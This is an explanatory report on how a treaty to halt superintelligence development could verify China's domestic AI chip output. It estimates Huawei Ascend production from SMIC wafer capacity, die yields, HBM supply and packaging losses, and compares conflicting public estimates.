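# Verifying how many AI chips China makes at home

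## What would have to be counted, and why export controls do not show it

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, so proposals to restrain AI by treaty often start with the chips. A halt regime is an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task), together with the bodies and checks that enforce it. No such agreement exists. One would limit the computing power anyone may use for training, but the limit could be enforced only on chips that the parties know about. A state could break the agreement by making chips that the other parties haven't counted and using them at a site they haven't inspected.

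Existing records offer a starting point for counting most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the large majority, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and American export controls require both companies to document a good deal about where the chips go. China is building a second supply chain around the designer Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC. This supply chain sells mostly to Chinese buyers.

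### From design to server

Engineers first lay out a chip's circuits in specialised software. Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend, is China's leading designer. Cambricon is a smaller rival, and the research group Epoch AI lists Biren, Baidu and Alibaba among other Chinese companies scaling up their own chips. The designer sends the finished design file to a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, the most advanced in China.

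In the foundry's factory, or fab, machines print the design onto round silicon wafers one layer at a time. They project light through patterned masks, then etch and coat the surface. A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, each called a die. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC makes its finest features by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

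Some dies have defects, so electrical tests are used to find the ones that work. The share that work is the yield. Testing is the first stage at which a count of wafers can be converted into a count of usable dies. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, which is probably why Huawei shrank its design. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two of about 400.

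The logic dies do the arithmetic, and they need fast memory next to them. Most advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the much smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Huawei has designed around the shortage. One version of its new chip, the 950PR, probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.

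Packaging then joins logic and memory on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. China is comparatively strong here because JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done outsourced packaging for decades. A failure at this step is expensive because it wastes good dies and good memory. This step also produces what people ordinarily call an AI chip, but "chip" can mean a single die as well as the finished package. Every 910C and 950 contains two logic dies, so confusing the two meanings would make a count wrong by a factor of two.

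Finally, the chips go into servers, which are wired together. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. The company plans to ship a successor in the last quarter of 2026 that links up to 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack.

### What export controls record

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship chips above a set performance level to China. The licence files are the most detailed record the export controls produce. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what applicants must disclose.

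The applicant reports how many units of the chip model it has shipped to American customers, along with the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export. The file describes how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and it names remote users in China and seven other places. Shipments of the model to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users, so the government knows the maximum allowed before any are exported.

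The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that advanced chips for a firm headquartered in China need a licence wherever the firm takes delivery. A further rule in November increased scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres overseas, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Foundries keep records too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry outside China to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips that need a licence. The foundry can rebut the presumption if the bureau has approved the designer or the packaging company, or if a newer designer meets set criteria. For those newer designers, the foundry must do customer checks beyond those already required and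 report to the government, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The reports are due every quarter, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this rule because a foundry may know little about the chips it makes. An earlier warning sign for foundries was a design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a modest die and have a packaging company build it into a much more powerful chip. Some contracts barred the foundry from studying the design file. Huawei gave these worries substance in 2024, when, by Epoch AI's account, it obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. The bureau settled on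 two facts that are hard to misstate: the manufacturing process, which the foundry already knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and packager can establish together. An inspector in China would face the same difficulty, and would need the packaging firms' records as well as SMIC's wafer records to count AI chips.

Outsiders can learn something about capacity from controls on equipment, but the controls are incomplete. The United States requires licences for many chipmaking tools and for HBM, and between May and July 2025 it also required them for design software. However, CXMT, the company on which China's HBM supply most depends, was not on the American list of restricted firms in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Most of the bonding and alignment tools for advanced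 packaging are not controlled. Sellers' accounts sometimes fill the gap. Epoch AI points to Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, whose China share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. But a tool sale is weak evidence of output, because the same machine can process wafers for phones or for data centres, and it can stand idle.

Export controls do not produce a count of Ascend chips that Huawei designs in China, SMIC manufactures, a Chinese firm packages with CXMT memory, and a Chinese cloud company buys. These chips have no exporter, so nobody applies for a licence or pays an American laboratory to test samples, and SMIC does not send the Commerce Department quarterly reports on Huawei. The United States claims legal authority over the chips, but that does not produce a count either. In May 2025 the department's Bureau of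 Industry and Security concluded that Huawei had developed the Ascend line in violation of American controls, and it warned that using the chips would also be a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bureau has had trouble inspecting users in China even where it has issued licences.

Newer enforcement methods have the same limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes ways to check where an exported chip is, who controls it and what it does. One estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted servers. Avellar suggests that such methods could later help monitor international AI agreements, which seems right for chips that cross a border. But they depend on an exporter that the American government can compel or an auditor it can accredit. For Ascend chips sold in China, Huawei or the Chinese government would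 have to take on that role.

Domestic production does leave a record abroad of the things China imports for it, including tools and parts such as the stockpiled memory that went into many earlier Ascends. That record will shrink as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones. Chip exports could add a little information. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei has begun to explore markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Customs records there would show what arrives, but nothing about the chips that stay in China.

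### What a halt regime would ask for

A draft treaty from November 2025 gives an idea of how precise a count would need to be. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would neither develop superintelligence nor allow anyone on their territory to do so. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it is missing.

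The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. To make those limits enforceable, it regulates chips, which it measures in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total for 16 H100s), counts as a covered cluster and is allowed only in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they would need a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

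Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of those clusters. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction. Under a separate article, the coalition would track new chips from the fab onwards.

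The state under suspicion writes its own chip register, so inspectors can visit every listed site and confirm that the chips are there without learning anything about chips elsewhere. Unlisted chips are harder to find when they are kept in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that ones with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. A government that wanted to hide chips would therefore spread them out. The best protection against that is an independent estimate of how many chips the country has, which for domestic chips has to be based on production.

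Scher and colleagues conclude that monitoring production looks quite feasible, though they mention China's emerging domestic chain as a caveat. Their main reason is that the supply chain is so narrow. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic dies, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate HBM. Monitoring may be feasible, but this argument doesn't work for China, because the Ascend chain is meant to do without any of those suppliers. A better argument is that the Chinese chain is also narrow, with one leading foundry and one large maker of HBM.

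They also suggest recognising AI chips by their large amounts of HBM, among other features, but this test needs changing because the 950PR probably has none. The draft's definition of a cluster works better because it limits computing capacity and total memory of any type. The 950PR and the 910C each carry 128 gigabytes, so eleven of either would exceed the memory limit. A single 64-chip rack of Huawei's new system would far exceed it.

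### How much there is to count

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To compare them with Nvidia's chips, it divides each model's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, or uses 16-bit speed for the 910C, which does not support the 8-bit format. The 1.5 million Ascends come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, an average of about 0.59 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the same year come to 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's by this measure. Analysts dispute the production figures, but the conversion rate matters whatever the true number of chips.

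The average covers two rather different chips. Epoch AI's mix for the year has 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which run at half the speed of an H100. The remaining 430,000 units are 910Cs, and each must count as about 0.79 of an H100 for the mix to add up to the total.

| 2026 output | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 (both versions) | 1.07 million | 0.51 | 540,000 |
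| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

A thousand missing chips could equal roughly 500 to 800 H100-equivalents, depending on the model, and the average per chip will change as Huawei stops making the 910C. The measure also leaves out memory speed and software. Because Huawei's software is weaker, the figures probably overstate what its chips do in practice.

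A count would also have to include chips from designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing output. If that holds for 2026, all Chinese designers will produce around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and a count that covered only Huawei would miss a fifth of them.

These numbers are small next to Nvidia's output, but Scher and colleagues argue that errors in them still matter, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. At its average 2026 rate, Huawei would finish nearly half a million more Ascends during the 120 days that the draft allows for the first register. One per cent of its output for the year is 15,000 chips, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would pass Scher and colleagues' threshold for prohibited training in about 32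 hours.

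## Estimating output from wafer capacity and yield

An outsider's estimate of China's output usually starts from the number of wafers SMIC can process and works forward to finished chips. It requires no access to the plants, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

*Chips per month = wafer starts × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip*

Wafer starts are the wafers a fab begins to process in a month. The share is the fraction of those wafers that carries AI chips instead of other products, such as phone processors. Yield applies twice, to the dies and to the finished packages. Doubling any of these doubles the estimate, but outsiders know some of them much better than others. Anyone who gets hold of an Ascend can open it, count the dies and measure them. Only SMIC, its customers and presumably the Chinese government know how many wafers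 carry Ascend dies.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

A widely used set of capacity figures comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They count the 7-nanometre class and anything finer (the name refers to a generation of manufacturing processes and no longer matches any dimension on the chip). They call the figures conservative and leave out the fabs Huawei is building for itself.

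Machine purchases are one clue to capacity. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that China bought 90 immersion lithography machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These machines print the finest features that Chinese fabs can make. But purchases of these or other tools don't show which chips they will make, and SMIC's repeated exposures take more machine time per wafer. Official descriptions of the fabs may also mislead. McGuire lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that supposedly develop 28-nanometre chips, and says the evidence points to more advanced work. An analyst who counted only the known 7-nanometre lines, the largest of which is at the subsidiary SMIC South, would miss any such production.

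SMIC reported using 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That average covers all its fabs, including those that make older chips, but it suggests that treating capacity as actual wafer starts adds an error of only a few per cent.

Revenue is much less informative. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC took in a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its co-chief executive credited unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related chips. The examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which are supporting parts, so nobody can calculate the number of Ascend wafers from "AI-related" sales.

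A year-end capacity figure overstates how many wafers the fab could process that year. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Logic wafers take months as well, so a production line that opens in the autumn adds little to that year's output.

### How many good dies a wafer gives

The standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is:

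*Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres in all advanced fabs, and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the circular edge. For the 910C's die of about 665 square millimetres, the result is 106.3 minus 25.8, or about 80. For the 950's die of about 400 square millimetres, it is 176.7 minus 33.3, or about 143. The true count also depends on the die's shape and the width of the cutting lanes, but the error should be small compared with the errors in the other inputs.

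Yield is harder. The simplest model is:

*Yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>*

*D* is the number of defects per square centimetre, and *A* is now in square centimetres. The formula gives the chance that a die has no defects, assuming that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die. The table applies it to both dies at 0.1 and 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Those densities are illustrative and do not come from SMIC.

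| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 51% | 67% |
| Good dies per wafer at 0.1 | 41 | 96 |
| Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | 26% | 45% |
| Good dies per wafer at 0.2 | 21 | 64 |

Shrinking the die let Huawei fit more dies on each wafer and increased the share that work. A wafer yields 2.3 times as many good dies at the lower defect density and three times as many at the higher one. Although a 950 is slower than a 910C, a wafer of 950 dies still provides more total computing power. With the conversion rates used earlier, it gives about 24 H100-equivalents at the lower defect density, against 16 for a wafer of 910C dies. At the higher defect density the figures are about 16 and 8, so the smaller die brings a larger proportional gain when SMIC's process is worse.

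The comparison assumes that both dies have the same defect density, which they probably don't. Huawei makes the 950 on N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production. SMIC has had longer to improve the previous process, N+2, whose first shipments SemiAnalysis dates to 2023. But N+3 would need about two-thirds more defects per square centimetre than N+2 to bring the 950's die yield down to the 910C's.

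The model is crude in other ways. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more dies than the formula predicts. A designer can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip. But some dies without such defects still fail because they run too slowly or use too much power.

Public figures for SMIC's yield are second-hand and worse than either column of the table. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Adamson, Khan and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips and put the likely yield of Nvidia's Blackwell generation at 60 to 80 per cent. If the Ascend estimates refer to the 910C's die, the model implies between 0.24 and 0.45 defects per square centimetre. At those densities, between 16 and 38 per cent of 950 dies would work.

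The bottom of that range is hard to reconcile with other estimates for SMIC. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, single-die 910Bs, or about 2.5 million good dies. At a yield of 5 per cent, a wafer has four good dies, so SMIC would have needed about 52,000 wafers a month, more than the 45,000 they thought it could process by the end of the year. At 20 per cent, it would have needed about 13,000, which is possible. Either the lowest yield is wrong or SMIC made far fewer dies than SemiAnalysis expected.

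Epoch AI's illustration falls within the reported range. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, and calculates that 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies made with the same process would work. If that assumption holds, the process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which implies yields of about 18 per cent for the 910C die and 35 per cent for the 950's.

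### Working backwards from 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. If all of them were 950s, Huawei would need 3 million good dies, which SMIC could make from about 2,600 wafers a month at the lower defect density or 3,900 at the higher one.

Packaging losses raise this somewhat. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. The next table uses Epoch AI's assumption of 80 per cent. The table's last two rows use the defect densities implied by the reported yields.

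| Defects per cm² | Yield of 950 die | Wafers a month before packaging losses | Wafers a month after packaging losses | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% | 2,600 | 3,300 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 3,900 | 4,900 | 8% |
| 0.24 | 38% | 4,600 | 5,800 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 10,600 | 13,200 | 22% |

Epoch AI's actual mix for the year includes 430,000 910Cs. If SMIC made all their dies as well, the total would be between 3,600 and 6,200 wafers a month at the illustrative densities, before packaging losses. The 910Cs would take about half of those wafers, though they are less than a third of the chips. But Huawei may have built many of them from dies it already had.

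On any of these assumptions, Ascends use a modest part of SMIC's advanced capacity as SemiAnalysis estimates it, so capacity sets only a very loose upper limit on output. If SMIC gave all 60,000 wafers a month to the 950, it could make dies for 23 to 35 million chips a year at the illustrative densities, at least fifteen times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce. Memory supply would stop Huawei from finishing anything like that number.

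The share given to AI chips therefore matters more than the yield. Between the best and worst yields in the table, the number of wafers needed changes by a factor of four, but the share could be 5 per cent, the third of capacity that SemiAnalysis uses in one scenario, or in principle all of it. The share can also change faster, because engineers improve a yield gradually, while SMIC and Huawei can agree to move wafers from one product to another. Each thousand wafers a month that SMIC switched from phone chips to 950s would supply between 390,000 and 580,000 more chips a year, before packaging losses. Satellite images would not show the switch, because both kinds of wafer go through the same building and largely the same machines.

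Outsiders know the share of SMIC's capacity used for Ascend dies only through analysts' models and company remarks. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the share was relatively low, since small phone processors made better business sense while yields on large dies were poor. They noted that this could change, because other Chinese phone makers still buy their processors from TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer of its own phone chips without leaving the country short of them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025) quotes a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. In November 2026, Ma reported, SMIC's co-chief executive said the company had adjusted its capacity allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand overall. He was speaking of the whole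 business, so his remark shows only that SMIC does reallocate capacity.

There is reason to doubt the 60,000 figure itself. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill, which is odd if Ascends need less than a tenth of the capacity. Phone chips don't seem to explain the shortage. At Epoch AI's assumed yield of 70 per cent, even 50 million phone dies a year would take only about 13,000 wafers a month. So either SMIC's usable capacity is well below 60,000, or its yields are near the bottom of the reported range, or other customers take more than outsiders realise. Either of the first two would leave less room for hidden production than there appears to be. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the answer changes the estimate by millions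 of chips a year.

In the SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues appear to overstate output, which would make the uncertainty look even larger. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". They were discussing the 910 series, and 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size, even if every one works. At the illustrative densities, between 420,000 and 820,000 would work each month, or about 5 to 10 million a year. Even with the smaller 950 die, the total would be 1.3 to 1.9 million a month.

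The article's other numbers fit a yearly reading. It says that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if not for the memory shortage, which means about 10 million dies, or fewer than a million a month. It also says that SMIC's entire advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of dies a year. The phrase should almost certainly be "millions a year", and taking it literally would overstate Chinese output by roughly a factor of ten.

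### Why the estimates for 2025 disagree

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Some of the gap is real disagreement, and some comes from counting different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported his testimony to Congress on 12 June. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes him as saying that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips would be "at or below 200,000". This is an upper limit on production, not a forecast of shipments, and the reported wording does not make clear whether it includes chips made from stockpiled foreign dies.

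In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs that year (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Huawei had told customers that 200,000 would be for sale, and it was keeping about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly state-linked projects. The same people put the total for the whole Ascend line at up to 1 million dies, which includes dies in inventory and relies on Huawei's internal yield estimates.

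SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 covers finished units of every Ascend model, with dies from both TSMC and SMIC, and 653,000 of them are 910Cs. SemiAnalysis calls the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 also covers finished units, regardless of who made the dies. The two figures are close, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI takes several inputs to its production model from SemiAnalysis.

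| Estimate | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Whose dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Wccftech | At most 200,000 | Capacity to produce Ascend chips | Not stated |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | About 300,000 | Planned 910Cs only | Includes inventory |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Up to 1 million | Dies for all Ascends | Includes inventory |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished Ascends | TSMC and SMIC |
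| Patel and colleagues | About 1.5 million | Ascends that SMIC's dies could supply | SMIC only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Finished Ascends | TSMC and SMIC |

Converting the figures to the same unit removes some of the disagreement. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, leaving up to 400,000 for other models. If all of those became single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made up to 700,000 Ascends, about 13 per cent fewer than SemiAnalysis's total. SemiAnalysis's 910C count would still be more than twice Bloomberg's. Kessler's limit is inconsistent with both estimates, unless he meant only what China could make with its own dies.

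Figures can also change as analysts repeat them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire says that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because it lacked memory. SemiAnalysis's September article puts the 2025 figure at 805,000. It does give a range similar to the one McGuire reports, 250,000 to 300,000, but for the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. McGuire also treats 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published a slightly higher number.

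None of the totals for finished chips is good evidence of SMIC's output, because Huawei had so many dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues put these at more than 2.9 million, and the sources relayed by Wccftech at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Together they would contain about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if a quarter of packages failed, the TSMC dies would have been enough for roughly all the chips shipped. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC did make dies in volume in 2025, but if so, many must have gone into storage, and an estimate of finished chips would not include them.

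Adamson and colleagues go further, pointing out that the projections for China mostly come from models of manufacturing capacity, and that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. They thought China might not yet have made these chips at production volume. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2025, but it is less persuasive for 2026. Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC, and the smaller die is what one would expect if the designer had lost access to a better foundry.

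Teardowns can establish who made a chip. SemiAnalysis opened its own teardown laboratory and first examined Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on N+3. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports that the laboratory measured a spacing of 32.5 nanometres between the finest wires and a transistor density 38 per cent below that of Intel's newest process. The same examination of a 950 would confirm the area and origin of its dies, but it would not show how many others exist or how many SMIC had to throw away.

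Most of the people who publish these numbers also take a position on American export controls. Patel and colleagues, McGuire and IFP all argue for keeping or tightening the controls, and Kessler was defending the government's record to lawmakers. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and the figures vary widely anyway. But an inspectorate would need estimates from people without a stake in that debate.

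Adamson and colleagues converted estimates from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Commerce Department into a common unit. For 2025, the estimates range from the equivalent of 40,000 to 146,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 150,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's later report describes this as 1 to 4 per cent of American output. For 2026, the range is about 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's estimate is the highest for 2025 but the lowest for 2026, because it expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory. Bloomberg's estimate, which reflects Huawei's own targets, is the highest for 2026.

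Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is above that whole range. The estimate covers 1.5 million chips, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Half of them are 950PRs, which probably need no HBM. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected about 300,000 Ascends for 2026, while Bloomberg's sources described plans for 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. At the illustrative yields, none of these totals would need more than about an eighth of the 60,000 wafers a month, so an outsider can't use wafer capacity to choose between them.

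## Checking the estimate against memory, packaging and shipments

SMIC's capacity sets only a loose upper limit on the estimate, so analysts also calculate output from the supply of the scarcest part. An Ascend chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic dies, and China has been much shorter of HBM than of logic wafers. If every AI chip needs HBM, the supply of HBM caps output however many logic dies SMIC makes.

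### From memory wafers to finished chips

HBM starts on the same kind of wafer as ordinary memory. The maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each die, fills them with copper, thins the dies and bonds them in stacks, usually eight or twelve high. Some dies fail before stacking, and some stacks crack or warp afterwards.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It forecasts nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. For eight-high stacks of HBM3, a generation that Korean makers have moved beyond, it assumes that 35 per cent of the dies and 70 per cent of the stacks work.

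The table shows one such wafer being made into Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that uses HBM. The die area is illustrative, and the packaging yield comes from Epoch AI.

| Step | Assumption | Left from one wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wafer | 120 mm² per die | 528 dies |
| Test the dies | 35% work | 185 dies |
| Stack them | 8 dies per stack | 23 stacks |
| Test the stacks | 70% work | 16 stacks |
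| Share them among chips | 4 stacks per 950DT | 4 chips |
| Package the chips | 80% work | 3.2 chips |

The number of wafers depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats 30,000 a month as the rate CXMT reaches in December 2026. It also assumes a five-month lag, so only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 can end up in 2026 chips. If CXMT started 5,000 a month until December 2025 and then raised the number by a constant percentage each month, the total is about 87,000. A full year at 30,000 a month would be 360,000, about four times as many, which is consistent with Epoch AI's report that its two timing assumptions cut its estimate by a factor of four.

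Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM at 75 per cent in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other designers compete for it. It also assigns Huawei all of XMC's output, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. Together these come to about 74,000 wafers, enough for about 240,000 950DTs at 3.2 chips per wafer. Epoch AI's median is also 240,000, though the inputs are too rough to expect such a close match.

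The result assumes the 96-gigabyte version of the chip. Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte version, probably with twelve-high stacks, and the same number of memory dies would make a third fewer chips of that version.

Reports on CXMT's progress conflict. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) says CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers to HBM3, twice Wang and colleagues' figure. But most reports suggest a slower start. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026. At the end of August, CXMT was making the next generation, HBM3E, only in small quantities, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. In October, HardverFokusz's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gave an overall yield of 20 per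 cent and expected mass production at the end of the year. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put the yield at 20 to 30 per cent. With a five-month lag, a wafer started in August can't be in a chip before January, so 240,000 looks high.

### How the 2025 forecast missed a million chips

One forecast made with this method has already been tested against events. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM.

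Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips agrees with SemiAnalysis's partly by coincidence, because the two estimates are for different chips. A 910C takes eight stacks of HBM and a 950DT takes four. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would contain 960,000 stacks, enough for only 120,000 910Cs. Epoch AI therefore expects about half as much Chinese HBM to reach finished Huawei chips as SemiAnalysis did.

The forecast for all Ascends fared much worse, because Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. Most of them use something other than Chinese HBM.

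| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably a slower type, made in China | 750,000 | Huawei's reported plan |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | Stockpile minus estimated use |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | SemiAnalysis's wafer figures |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Revenue of suspected suppliers |

These are estimates too, and the largest is only a plan. But the 950PR certainly exists, since Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported what buyers were paying for it in January and September. If Huawei makes half the planned number, the 950PRs alone will outnumber all the chips SemiAnalysis thought Chinese HBM could support.

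Foreign HBM accounts for about 510,000 of the unexpected chips. Patel and colleagues had allowed for this by making their forecast conditional on no smuggling. To estimate how much HBM was smuggled, Epoch AI looks at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It treats revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 a gigabyte. It also assumes that smuggled HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, which left enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI calls both the estimate and this assumption highly speculative.

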